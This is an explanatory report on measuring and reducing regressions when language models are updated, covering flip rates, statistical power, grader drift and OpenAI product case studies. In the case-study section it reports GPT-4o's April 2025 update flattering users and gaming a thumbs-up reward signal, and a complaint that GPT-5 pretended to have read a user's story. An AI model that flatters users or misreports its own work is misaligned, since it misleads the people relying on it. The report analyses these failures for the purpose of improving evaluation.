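A request such as "Write an email to my manager" has no single right response to use as a label, and two good responses may share few words. Khani and Ribeiro suggest that users could instead say whether a response fits their concept. Each concept's local model would then predict whether a response fits, much like a small reward model, and the developer would train the shared model to satisfy all the local models.

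The recheck could work as follows. Let *a*ᵢ(*x*, *y*) be the local judge's estimate of the chance that user *i* would accept response *y* to prompt *x*. For prompts within that user's concept, the developer has the old and new models write responses and calculates

average *a*ᵢ for the old model − average *a*ᵢ for the new model

A large positive number means the update has probably made the model worse for that user. For example, if one user asked for short emails and a later user taught the model to explain the background, the first user's judge should flag the longer emails. This is effectively a no-regression constraint applied to concepts instead of groups. It requires only a record of what each person accepts, not a right answer.

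The judges would be far less reliable than CoAlign's local models. The sentiment of a sentence about batteries follows a fairly simple pattern, but whether an email is good depends on its tone, content and purpose. Even GPT-4o was poor at predicting which model PRISM-X's participants would like best. Chat models also respond differently each time, so if an update causes a fault in 5% of responses to a prompt, ten samples will miss it 60% of the time. And users would have to read whole responses, which takes much longer than labeling a sentence.

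Training against the judges would make their scores even less reliable, as with any reward model. The developer should therefore set aside some of each user's judgments and use them only for checking. Classifiers have a milder version of this problem. Ribeiro and Lundberg note that a test loses its value as a test once it becomes training data, but they consider this acceptable because AdaTest makes it easy to find new ones.

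Developers can check some requests without a learned judge. AdaTest supports tests that require a translation to contain a certain word, or that run a toxicity classifier on the model's continuation of a sentence. A bilingual speaker with no technical background found 32 errors in a commercial translation system with AdaTest and 4 without it. A developer could use similar tests to check a word limit or a ban on emojis after every update, but people or learned judges would still have to assess warmth and clarity.

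*Botender* (Kuo, Seering and colleagues, 2025), a later system for chat, also uses generated cases but has no local models. It lets members of an online community design a shared chatbot together. Anyone can propose a change to the bot's instructions. The software then generates concrete situations and shows how the bot would respond, choosing cases likely to reveal unwanted behavior or a difference of opinion. Members discuss the cases, vote on them, revise the instructions, and adopt the change when they largely agree.

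Participants in an online experiment thought these cases revealed more ways to improve the bot, and were more likely to bring out disagreements within a community, than ordinary generated tests. Kuo and colleagues then ran Botender in six Discord communities for five days, during which members adapted their bots to local needs and norms.

Botender changes a prompt and leaves the model's weights alone, so one community's decision can't affect another's bot, and members can undo a change by restoring the old text. It stores no model of what each member wants, so nothing in the system represents someone who is absent when the others vote. CoAlign's local models were designed to do that for classifiers. But Botender doesn't assume that there is one right answer, and members who disagree about a case can argue about it before the bot changes.

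## Measuring who got worse after an update

CoAlign rechecks each user's concept separately, but developers usually compare versions of a chatbot by average score. The average can rise even when the new model fails people the old one served well. To find those people, developers have to compare the two models case by case and group by group.

### What an average hides

Suppose a developer has 200 test cases for one group of users. The old model passes 160 of them and the new one passes 164, a gain of two percentage points. But the new model fails 12 cases that the old one passed, and each of these is a negative flip.

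| | New model passes | New model fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model passes | 148 | 12 | 160 |
| Old model fails | 16 | 24 | 40 |
| Total | 164 | 36 | 200 |

The *negative flip rate* is 12/160, or 7.5% of the cases the old model passed. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (Xie, Lai and colleagues, 2021), which brought this measure from image recognition to language tasks, divides by all cases instead, which here gives 12/200, or 6%. Dividing by the old model's passes shows how much of what worked has stopped working. Dividing by all cases makes the rate easier to relate to the average pass rate, which changes by the share of cases gained minus the share lost, here 8% − 6% = 2%. Researchers use both versions, so their figures aren't always comparable.

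*Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (Zhang, 2026) compares ways to make a small image-and-text model decline questions it can't answer. One existing method lowered the model's accuracy on answerable questions by only 0.37 points, but the model lost 62 correct answers while correcting 41 wrong ones. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) reports much larger turnover between two versions of Mistral 7B. The newer version scored 1.8 points higher on a set of math problems but failed 248 of the 449 that the older one had solved.

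Commercial models show the same pattern. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) ran 900 public test questions 50 times each on three successive OpenAI models. They counted a question as better or worse only if its pass rate moved by at least 20 points and the change was statistically significant.

| Update | Test | Change in average | Questions better | Questions worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
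| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Graduate-level knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Olympiad math | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Following instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Graduate-level knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Olympiad math | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Following instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

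Every row contains both gains and losses. Xu and Wu deliberately chose tests with many questions that the models answered correctly only some of the time, so easier tests would probably show less change.

### Building a test suite for preferences

Preferences usually don't have a right answer, so to test whether an updated model still satisfies the ones it used to, the developer needs a *regression suite* in which each case pairs a prompt with a description of what a particular user or group wants. The developer then runs the old and new models on every case.

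The developer should collect cases from ordinary conversations in which users were satisfied with the old model, including with things they had never asked for, as well as from complaints. Complaints alone are a poor source because a regression affects something the old model got right, which users had no reason to complain about.

In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) studied such unstated wishes. They drew up 20 requirements for each of three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. Each prompt stated ten of the requirements for its task and left out the other ten. They then compared three versions of GPT-4o and three of Llama 3 70B, all from 2024.

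Across stated and unstated requirements, the newer model met a requirement less often in 22.9% of cases. A drop of more than 20% occurred for 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the rate for stated ones. For example, GPT-4o's August version was 48% less likely than its May version to "produce skimmable outputs", and a developer who had never thought to ask for skimmable text would have had no test for it.

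Listing every requirement in the prompt isn't a good solution, because the models followed each one less reliably as the list grew. The requirements came from existing prompts and GPT-4o's suggestions, and human annotators kept those they considered important. They are plausible, but the study doesn't show how many real users missed the lost behavior.

Each case also needs a grader that judges answers by what the user wants. In Xu and Wu's results, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points below GPT-5.5 on the instruction-following test under strict grading, but only 0.04 points below it when the grader overlooked superficial differences in format. The update would have been a regression for a company whose software reads the answers automatically, but a person reading them might not have noticed.

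*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends keeping a fixed test suite and rerunning it whenever the model or the prompt templates change. The proposed suite includes earlier failures and tests for bias. The wording of the answers can change as long as they still meet the requirements.

One run per case is unreliable because a model's answers vary. Suppose the old and new models each pass a case 90% of the time. If each is run once, the old model will pass and the new one will fail 0.9 × 0.1 = 9% of the time, which counts as a negative flip although nothing has changed. If all cases were like this, 10% of the old model's passes would appear to flip, so the 12 flips in the opening example could all be noise.

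Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, ran 2,000 multiple-choice questions ten times each on Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B. Comparing a single run of each model flagged 329 questions as changed, but 83 of these had not changed reliably across the ten runs. The comparison also missed 179 of the 425 questions that had changed reliably.

Developers can check for noise by shuffling the results. Xu and Wu pooled each question's 100 results from two models, assigned them to the models at random, and repeated the analysis 1,000 times. At least 95% of the shuffles produced no changed questions. When Cacioli ran a similar check on an update from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3, 254 questions had gotten reliably worse by the study's main criterion, but 5% of the shuffles produced 299 or more, so chance could explain the losses.

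For open-ended answers, the grader can compare the old and new responses to the same prompt without knowing which is which. A 50% win rate for the new model then means no change on average. The win rate doesn't show how much worse the losing responses are, so *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) scores each response separately and reports the share of cases that got worse and the average size of the drop. In one test, updating Llama 1 to Llama 2 raised the average score for summaries from 32.1 to 32.3, but 49% of the summaries scored lower than before.

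Finally, the developer should report the results for each group. Cacioli's results, which are broken down by subject instead of by user, show why. Llama 3.1 improved on economics, law and psychology but got worse at physics, while Qwen 3 improved on economics, psychology and physics but got worse at law. The same update could therefore help a lawyer and hurt a physics student, or the reverse. A group's average can also hide losses, since a 50% win rate may mean that half its members strongly prefer the new style and half strongly prefer the old one.

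### How many comparisons each group needs

Suppose a developer wants to detect a fall in a group's win rate from *p*₀ = 50% to some lower value *p*₁. The number of comparisons needed is approximately

*n* = [1.96 √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.84 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))]² / (*p*₀ − *p*₁)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when nothing has changed, counting both false gains and false losses. The 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real fall, called its *power*. Small losses take far more comparisons to detect than large ones.

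| True win rate of the new model | Comparisons for one group | Comparisons per group, with a strict correction for testing 50 groups |
|---|---|---|
| 48% | 4,900 | 10,700 |
| 45% | 780 | 1,700 |
| 40% | 190 | 420 |
| 30% | 47 | 100 |

These figures assume that the comparisons are independent, but one person's judgments tend to resemble each other. If each person makes ten judgments and the correlation between them is 0.1, the developer needs 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 times as many comparisons. Detecting a fall to 45% would then take nearly 1,500 comparisons from about 150 people. Running the same prompt many times makes the result for that prompt more precise, but the developer still needs a wider range of prompts and people.

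Testing many groups also produces false alarms. A developer who tests 50 unchanged groups at the 5% level should expect 50 × 0.05 = 2.5 false alarms, about half of which will look like losses. The *Bonferroni correction*, used in the table's last column, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each group's result must be significant at the 0.1% level. This limits the chance of any false alarm to 5%, but it makes real losses easier to miss. With 780 comparisons per group, the chance of detecting a fall to 45% drops from 80% to about 31%.

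Xu and Wu used the less strict *Benjamini-Hochberg procedure*, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the results it flags. With 50 groups, the developer sorts them from smallest to largest *p*-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme if nothing had changed. The smallest *p*-value has a limit of 0.001, the next 0.002, and so on up to 0.05. The procedure flags the group with the largest *p*-value that is within its limit, and every group before it. Suppose the four smallest are 0.0004, 0.0015, 0.0028 and 0.0039, and all the others exceed their limits. Benjamini-Hochberg flags all four of these groups, and Bonferroni flags only the first.

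If flagging a group only leads to more testing, missing a real loss is usually worse than raising a false alarm. The developer can therefore screen all the groups at the usual 5% level and retest the flagged ones on new cases. An unchanged group has a 2.5% chance of being flagged as worse in each test, so its chance of being flagged as worse in both is about 0.06%.

Losses are still hard to detect in very small groups. With 30 comparisons, a loss is statistically significant only if the new model wins nine or fewer. If its true win rate is 45%, the test detects the loss only about 7% of the time. For an 80% chance of detection, the true win rate must be about 25% or lower. Published results for groups often use samples not much larger than this, such as the 50 prompts in Chakraborty and colleagues' max-min experiment.

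A small group may have been made worse off even if a test finds no significant loss. If the new model wins 15 of 30 comparisons, the 95% confidence interval for its win rate runs from about 31% to 69%. A developer who wants to enforce a no-regression constraint has to show that any loss is within the tolerance. For a tolerance of five percentage points, this takes about 780 comparisons even if the group has lost nothing. Xu and Wu put uncertain results in a separate category instead of counting them as unchanged. For the update to GPT-5.5, this category included a quarter of the instruction-following prompts even after 50 runs per model.

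Developers can get steadier estimates for small groups by merging them or by using a statistical model that pulls their results toward the overall average, but both approaches can hide an unusual harm to one group. It may be better to collect comparisons over several releases, always against the same older model, or to interview people in the group.

### When the grader is wrong

Automatic graders make large samples affordable, but they also make mistakes. Suppose a grader picks the response a user would prefer 80% of the time and errs at random. A true win rate of 45% will then appear as

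0.8 × 0.45 + 0.2 × 0.55 = 47%

Detecting this smaller fall takes about 2,200 comparisons instead of 780.

Collecting more comparisons does not correct a grader's bias. If a group wants short answers and the grader scores long ones higher, an update that makes answers longer will look like an improvement for that group. The developer can detect this by asking some of the group's members to judge the same responses. Each group needs its own check, because a grader that agrees well with people overall may still misjudge what a minority prefers.

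Automatic graders are more reliable when the question is specific. Those used by Yang and colleagues agreed with people 95.6% of the time about whether a response met a written requirement. GPT-4o had a much harder task in PRISM-X, where it had to predict which response a person would like best overall.

A grader's ratings can also change when its underlying model does. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, tested graders that rate how relevant a passage is to a search query. When they replaced GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 mini and kept the same instructions, about 28% of the ratings stopped matching a human's. That was nearly half of the ratings that had matched. Moving from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash caused only 2.3% to stop matching. In essay scoring, *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) reports that all five version changes it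 examined altered how severely the judge graded.

If the developer grades the old chatbot with an old grader and the new chatbot with a new one, a shift in grading can look like a change in the chatbot. Saving the old responses lets the developer regrade them with the new grader. A more detailed rubric doesn't reliably prevent these shifts. When Yu and colleagues had the models answer a fixed set of questions about each passage, the damage from switching to GPT-5 mini fell from 28.0% to 11.5%, but the damage from replacing Gemini 2.5 Flash with 3.5 Flash rose from 4.8% to 11.5%.

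Developers can also have a language model play the user, but a simulated user's preferences come mainly from its written profile. Someone may rely on skimmable answers without mentioning it, and a simulation based on their profile probably wouldn't complain when the answers became dense. Simulated users can also be too easily satisfied, as Kongsilp's customers were. They may help developers find possible regressions cheaply, but real users still need to confirm those regressions.

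### Predicting which cases will break

Thorough testing takes so many comparisons that it would help to know in advance which cases an update is likely to break. Sheng and Lu looked for warning signs in six updates of open models, nearly all with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using six benchmarks that covered multiple-choice questions, math and programming. In the five main updates, the new model failed between 2.6% and 55.2% of the cases the old one had got right, depending on the update and the benchmark.

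One possible warning sign was low confidence, meaning that the new model gave its answer a low probability. Others compared the two models, for example by measuring how much more probability the new model gave its answer than the old model did. Sheng and Lu scored each sign by how often it ranked a randomly chosen flip as riskier than a case the new model still got right, so guessing would score 50%.

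No signal worked best in every case. The new model's confidence scored 82 to 85% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, but only 57 to 68% on the harder math benchmark. Comparing the two models helped most often on hard math and programming, but not for every update. Combining several comparisons rarely beat the best single one.

These scores cover only cases that the old model had answered correctly, which a developer often can't identify once the model is in use. Without that information, confidence scored 59 to 63% on MMLU-Pro. Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests, chosen by comparing the two models, back to the old model. On one programming test, this repaired 29% of the flips and raised accuracy by 1.8 points, but there were only 17 flips. On two other tests, accuracy stayed the same or fell slightly.

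The study tested correctness in fairly small models, so other signals might work for preferences or larger models. But a model can be confident in a correct answer whose tone a user dislikes, and a check for low confidence would miss that regression. So developers can't safely limit their tests to the cases that one such signal marks as risky.

### Training a model to break less

*Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) found negative flips in at least 1.55% of cases, even after changes as small as a new random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training.

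Xie and colleagues' 2021 study introduced methods for reducing flips in language tasks. They wanted to minimize the usual training loss while keeping the negative flip rate below a limit. The flip rate changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient to train on. They replaced it with a KL penalty, a form of distillation that pulls the new model's predictions toward the old model's, and applied it only to examples that were negative flips at that point in training. They also tried an *ensemble*, in which five new models vote on each answer.

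The tests of both methods used BERT, a small language model from 2018. The table shows averages over seven tasks, with flips as a share of all cases.

| Update | Training | Accuracy | Negative flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same size, retrained | Ordinary | 84.1% | 4.3% |
| Same size, retrained | Distillation | 85.8% | 3.0% |
| Same size, retrained | Ensemble | 85.4% | 1.9% |
| Larger model | Ordinary | 86.1% | 4.6% |
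| Larger model | Distillation | 87.3% | 2.9% |
| Larger model | Ensemble | 86.7% | 3.6% |

Neither method lowered average accuracy. But the ensemble requires running five models, and distillation slightly increased flips on two of the seven tasks when the model stayed the same size.

MUSCLE adapts distillation to language models with a separate adapter for each task. It starts from the new model's adapter and trains it further on the same task. Training keeps the adapted model close to the new model where it predicts the right next token and pulls it toward the old model where it doesn't. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages, this reduced flips between Llama 1 and Llama 2 from 10.3% to 6.1% of all cases and raised accuracy from 72.9% to 79.5%.

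MUSCLE usually preserved or improved accuracy, but it did worse when the old model was very weak. Phi 1 solved 3.4% of a set of grade-school math problems, while Phi 1.5 solved 30.0%. Applying MUSCLE to this update lowered Phi 1.5's accuracy to 27.0% and barely reduced the flips. Echterhoff and colleagues also warn that training toward an old model may pass on its biases.

A limit on flips can also reduce the intended improvement. In Zhang's study, the original model correctly declined 54.6% of unanswerable questions. Zhang's method replaces an answer with "none of the above" when a score suggests the question is unanswerable. When tuned to lose no correct answers on a separate set of questions, the method correctly declined 61.9% and lost no correct answers in the main test. With a limit of 0.5%, it correctly declined 74.1% and lost eight correct answers. At the default setting, with no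 limit, it correctly declined 92.2% and lost 298 correct answers.

These methods limit the total number of flips but not how they are distributed among users. Suppose an update causes 40 flips in 1,000 cases, 50 of which came from one group. The overall rate is 4% whether the flips are spread evenly or all 40 fall on that group. To protect the group, the developer has to set a separate limit for it and decide which cases pass based on what its members want.

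## Product updates that some users experienced as a loss

A developer can run all the usual tests and still release an update that many users want reversed. OpenAI did so twice in 2025 with GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model at the time. In April, the company released a new version of GPT-4o and withdrew it within days. In August, it replaced that model with GPT-5, and some users campaigned to get GPT-4o back.

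### The update that flattered people

OpenAI finished releasing the April update on April 25, 2025. Its *Model Release Notes* for that day describe improvements in when the model saved memories and how well it solved scientific and technical problems. But OpenAI later acknowledged that the new version also flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

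OpenAI's first account of the failure, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes it to too much focus on short-term feedback. The second attributes it to a combination of causes in the update, including changes to memory, fresher data, and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

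The second account also gives the results of the checks before release.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automatic tests on fixed questions | Generally good |
| Trial with a small share of users | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on sessions with in-house experts | Some said the model felt slightly off, but the sessions didn't explicitly flag flattery |
| Specific test for flattery | None in the release process |

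OpenAI trusted the users' reactions over its experts' unease and later called this the wrong decision. The trial was a weak check because one of its measures was the thumbs-up rate, which the new reward signal had trained the model to raise.

This case shows that people can like each answer and still be worse off after weeks of flattery, which average comparisons can miss. OpenAI hasn't published the trial's results by user group, so the case doesn't show whether a majority gained at a minority's expense.

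By Sunday, staff could see a problem with the model's behavior. That night they changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation), which quickly reduced the problem. They started restoring the earlier version on Monday.

OpenAI then added tests for flattery to its release process. It also promised to treat problems with honesty, reliability or personality as grounds for blocking a release, even when user trials look good. It promised to announce subtle changes and their known limitations, and to let volunteers try some updates early.

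Asking users for comments can reveal problems that click data doesn't. In November 2026, OpenAI gave a small group of Pro subscribers a version of ChatGPT that merged its modes for conversation and work tasks, and invited feedback. TechRadar's *‘Every bit of personality I worked hard to craft is completely gone’* reports that one of them complained of losing the personality they had worked to create. OpenAI heard such complaints before the wider release, which it planned for December.

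Automatic monitoring works better when the developer already measures what goes wrong. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to another model, o4-mini, after less than a week. The update was meant to improve the length of responses, but monitoring software detected a rise in flagged content.

A smaller mistake in 2026 took longer to fix. On January 10, OpenAI reduced the time GPT-5.2 spent thinking on its Standard and Light settings because users preferred faster answers. The same update accidentally reduced thinking time on the Extended setting, meant for people who want more thorough reasoning. OpenAI restored it on February 4. A change made for users who wanted speed had interfered with what other users wanted, through the product's settings rather than the model's weights.

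### A loss that the tests caught

In October 2026, OpenAI tried to make GPT-6 Luna, the model used by ChatGPT's free users and subscribers to the low-cost Go plan, less flattering and its answers shorter. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos* (2026), citing OpenAI's safety documentation, reports that the update made the model worse in other ways. The table shows results on OpenAI's own sets of health questions.

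| Measure | October 7 version | October 29 version |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer length, in characters | 3,361 | 2,970 |
| HealthBench, adjusted for length | 50.4 | 48.2 |
| HealthBench Hard | 27.2 | 22.8 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.0 | 93.3 |
| HealthBench Professional | 48.2 | 47.4 |
| MentalHealthBench | 51.7 | 48.7 |

The new mental health score has a standard error of about one point. If the old score was equally precise, a three-point drop is unlikely to be due to chance. The new version also made more factual errors than the October 7 version on all six of OpenAI's measures.

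The update still made fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Luna, the August model, so a developer who compared it only with that model would have seen an improvement. But people who had used the October 7 version for three weeks got a less accurate model. A developer who measures losses against a fixed older model therefore also needs to compare each update with the version it replaces.

OpenAI knew about the losses and released the update anyway. That may have been reasonable, but outsiders can't easily judge because, as Infobae notes, OpenAI's announcement gave no results comparing flattery before and after the update. The published scores also don't show which users lost most, though people who ask ChatGPT about symptoms probably lost more than people who ask for recipes.

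### What people missed about GPT-4o

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and seven other models from ChatGPT. Willison (2025) noted in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that there was no transition period. Old conversations reopened in the nearest GPT-5 equivalent. The next day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers, and by August 12 all paying users could select it again. According to TechBriefly's *OpenAI to keep 4o model after user backlash* (2025), Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, called not continuing to offer GPT-4o "a miss" and said the level of users' attachment to the model had surprised him.

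*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 English posts with the hashtag #keep4o from the first nine days. About 13% described GPT-4o as part of the user's work, 27% expressed an emotional attachment to it, and some did both. One person who used GPT-4o as a partner in a creative business described losing it without notice as a huge blow.

The way OpenAI removed the model also seems to have mattered. Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were more likely than other posts to make demands about users' rights (28% compared with 15%), but not significantly more likely to express grief or betrayal. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that a transition period might have prevented some of the anger, even without any change to GPT-5.

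*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) collected 61,846 posts with the same hashtag from August 2025 to March 2026. Of these, 22,879 gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing changes to it. The table shows how often each reason appeared, with up to two reasons counted per post.

| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or an ongoing relationship | 37% |
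| Conversational style and quality of responses | 31% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28% |
| Wider social and ethical concerns | 25% |
| Personalized help and a shared working history | 11% |

These percentages describe people who joined a campaign to keep the model. Users who preferred GPT-5, or didn't notice the change, had little reason to post under #keep4o. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in August 2025. Wu's posts came from 6,270 accounts, fewer than one for every 100,000 users, and Lai's came from 381. Wu also used GPT-4o mini to classify the posts, and has so far checked only part of the classifications against other models and a human reader.

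Some of the posts describe problems that OpenAI could have tested for, though they can't show how many users were worse off. A Reddit user quoted in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) had relied on GPT-4o for sharp critiques of fiction and complained that GPT-5 pretended to have read the story. A developer could test this by asking both models about details from a set of stories.

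The claim that GPT-5 was colder is harder to test. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical assessment of several generations of GPT models, notes that no earlier published study had measured it. The paper concludes that the important difference was in something other than empathy. People may still have missed GPT-4o's particular way of expressing sympathy, which a general empathy score might not capture.

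GPT-5 may have been better on average, but if only 1% of 700 million users lost something important, seven million people were worse off. OpenAI hasn't published a comparison that shows how many actually were.

### Keeping the old model and repairing the new one

Bringing GPT-4o back helped paying users almost immediately but didn't improve GPT-5. Fixing GPT-5 took months and could help free users too. OpenAI (2026) says feedback from GPT-4o users helped shape GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let people adjust qualities such as warmth and enthusiasm. These controls condition the model on each user's preferences, so people who liked GPT-5's manner could keep it.

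Repairs can also fail or cause new problems. Altman admitted that GPT-5.2 wrote less well because the company had concentrated on coding, reasoning and math, according to ABP Live's *OpenAI May Kill ChatGPT-4o For Good, & Users Are Furious About It*. Other users complained that ChatGPT kept telling them to calm down when they only wanted information. OpenAI reduced this in GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026, according to Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT’s New Update Will ‘Reduce the Cringe’ Factor*. In its release notes for that model, OpenAI acknowledged that benchmarks don't always capture problems with tone and conversational flow.

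If a company keeps an old model available, users are still exposed to its faults. Before GPT-5's release, OpenAI said that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognize signs of delusion or emotional dependency. In September 2025, the company confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to another model during sensitive or emotional conversations, whichever model the user had selected. Users who had asked for GPT-4o back for emotional support could therefore get a different model in those conversations.

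OpenAI saw less emotional reliance on ChatGPT as an improvement, while some users saw it as the loss of a companion. A regression test can show that the model now responds differently, but not which view is right. Before applying a no-regression constraint, the developer would have to decide whether a user's welfare means what the user wants or what the developer thinks is good for them.

### How long old versions remain available

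On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. This gave users about two weeks' notice, although Altman had promised "plenty of notice" the previous August. OpenAI explained that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

Some users objected that the 0.1% figure was low because GPT-4o was no longer the default and only paying users could select it. If one user in 20 had a paid plan, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the choice. A daily figure also leaves out people who used the model once a week, and a count of users doesn't measure how much each would lose.

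OpenAI gave more notice for some later retirements. On May 28, 2026, it announced that it would remove GPT-4.5 from ChatGPT in 30 days and o3 in 90. Businesses often get extra time. OpenAI let business and education customers keep GPT-4o until April 3 in custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT they had set up for particular tasks, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* describes a setting that lets organizations keep using selected older models for a limited period.

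OpenAI usually keeps old models available longest in its API, which lets other companies' software use them. But several versions shared the name "GPT-4o". On February 17, 2026, OpenAI removed the API version that was updated along with ChatGPT, as Wu notes, which left a fixed version from November 2024 as the newest. Someone who moved to the API after that could no longer get the GPT-4o they had been talking to. *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026), from the small technology site Digital Matters, reports that OpenAI will remove GPT-4o from the API altogether in January 2027.

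Customers can also lose model versions they have trained themselves. Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026) lists fine-tuned models among those due to stop working that day. An adapter only works with the model it was trained on, so when the developer retires that model, the user has to train a new adapter and check again that it does what they want.

Developers have several reasons not to keep every version. OpenAI wants to focus on improving the models most people use. Running old models also takes up processors, and Altman gave this as the reason for limiting GPT-4.5 to the most expensive plan. A long list of models also confuses people. Willison points out that many users had stayed with GPT-4o because it was the default, so they missed a year of improvements. OpenAI partly solved the problem of the long list in August 2025 by hiding most older models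 behind a setting. Cost and safety are stronger reasons to remove a model, since a hidden one still needs processors and can still give dangerous advice.

Users of different companies' models have repeatedly complained that a new version is worse than the one before it. *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (Blake, 2026) reports that OpenAI set the date in November 2026 while it was introducing GPT-6.2, which some users called inferior. In Future of Being Human's *Why I'm falling out of love with Claude*, a writer says that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 replaced the style he had valued in Opus 4.5 with clichés, and that giving it more guidance on style made the results worse.

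In about 3.5% of the posts in Wu's study that contained a demand, users asked for a way to preserve GPT-4o in the long term or run it independently, for example through the release of its weights. With the weights, people could keep using the model after OpenAI stopped offering it, but they would have to pay for the computers themselves, and OpenAI could no longer correct the model's faults or redirect sensitive conversations.

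## What open-source development offers and where the comparison fails

If the people who campaigned to keep GPT-4o had had its weights, they could also have changed the model and shared the result, as programmers do with open-source software. Open-source projects let thousands of people change one program without constantly breaking it for each other, and people who share a language model need a similar way to change it.

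Raffel (2023), in *Building Machine Learning Models Like Open Source Software*, proposes that a large community keep improving each model, as happens with open-source software. He first made the argument in 2021, when research groups usually released a model once and never updated it. He points out that the programming language Python would lack Unicode support and thousands of bug fixes if it had never been updated after its first release. Part of his aim is to shift power away from big companies. Those companies now update their chatbots often, but outsiders still have little part in that work.

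Khani and Ribeiro make a narrower comparison, likening CoAlign's recheck of earlier users' concepts to regression testing in software.

### Versions, merges and releases

Most open-source projects use Git, a program that records every change to a set of files. The table lists the main steps in such a project and the closest equivalent of each in a language model.

| Practice | In software | Closest counterpart in a model |
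|---|---|---|
| Diff | A list of the lines that changed | A list of changed weights, or of prompts that now get different answers |
| Commit | A saved version with a note of who changed what | Saved weights, or the data that produced them |
| Merge | Combining two people's changes | Averaging weights, or training on both people's data |
| Automated test | Running the program and checking the results | Running prompts and grading the answers |
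| Maintainer's review | A trusted person reads a change and accepts or rejects it | A trusted person reads the contributed examples or rules |
| Release | A numbered version for users | A numbered version of the weights |
| Revert | Undoing one change and keeping the later ones | Retraining without one contribution |
| Fork | A separate copy that other people develop | A copy of the weights, or a separate adapter |

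Kandpal, Lester, Raffel and colleagues (2023) built Git-Theta, a tool for several of these steps. The usual Git extension for large files, Git LFS, stores a whole new copy of a model if even one weight changes. Git-Theta divides the model into blocks, such as its weight matrices, and stores only the blocks that changed. If someone trained an adapter, Git-Theta stores only the adapter's small matrices.

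The team used Git-Theta to save successive versions of T0 3B, a language model with 3 billion parameters. A version trained with LoRA took up 0.27 gigabytes, compared with 11.4 in Git LFS. Versions in which all the weights had changed still took up more than 10 gigabytes. Git-Theta was also slower, taking over 14 minutes to record the first version, while Git LFS took less than three. These drawbacks are tolerable, so commits are the part of the comparison with open-source development that works best.

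Diffs work less well. Git-Theta lists the blocks that someone added, changed or removed, but a reviewer can learn almost nothing from that list about how the model will behave. Git-Theta also ignores extremely small differences in the weights, which Kandpal and colleagues acknowledge might affect the model's predictions. To rule that out, they would have to run the model on every kind of input it could receive. CoAlign's recheck is closer to a useful diff because it finds sentences that the old and new models label differently, though only within the concepts users have taught it.

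When two people have changed the same block, Git-Theta lets the user keep either version, discard both changes, or average the two. Suppose the original weights are W and the two people's changes are Δ₁ and Δ₂. The average is

½(W + Δ₁) + ½(W + Δ₂) = W + ½Δ₁ + ½Δ₂

so each change goes in at half strength. With ten contributors, each change would go in at a tenth.

In the team's test, averaging a model trained on one logical-inference task with a model trained on another raised the score on the first task. The two tasks were similar, but training on a third task of the same kind had slightly lowered that score earlier in the test. Raffel warns that averaging can make a model worse when contributors train on very different data, as people with different preferences would. If two people's changes are exact opposites, the average is the original model, which both wanted to change.

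Raffel suggests numbering model releases the way software releases are numbered. A *patch* release would change only some of the weights and guarantee no significant loss on a list of supported tasks. A *minor* release could change the model's structure while keeping most of the weights, and a *major* release could replace the model entirely. The patch guarantee is a no-regression constraint applied to tasks instead of people. Like any such constraint, it wouldn't protect someone who relies on a behavior missing from the list.

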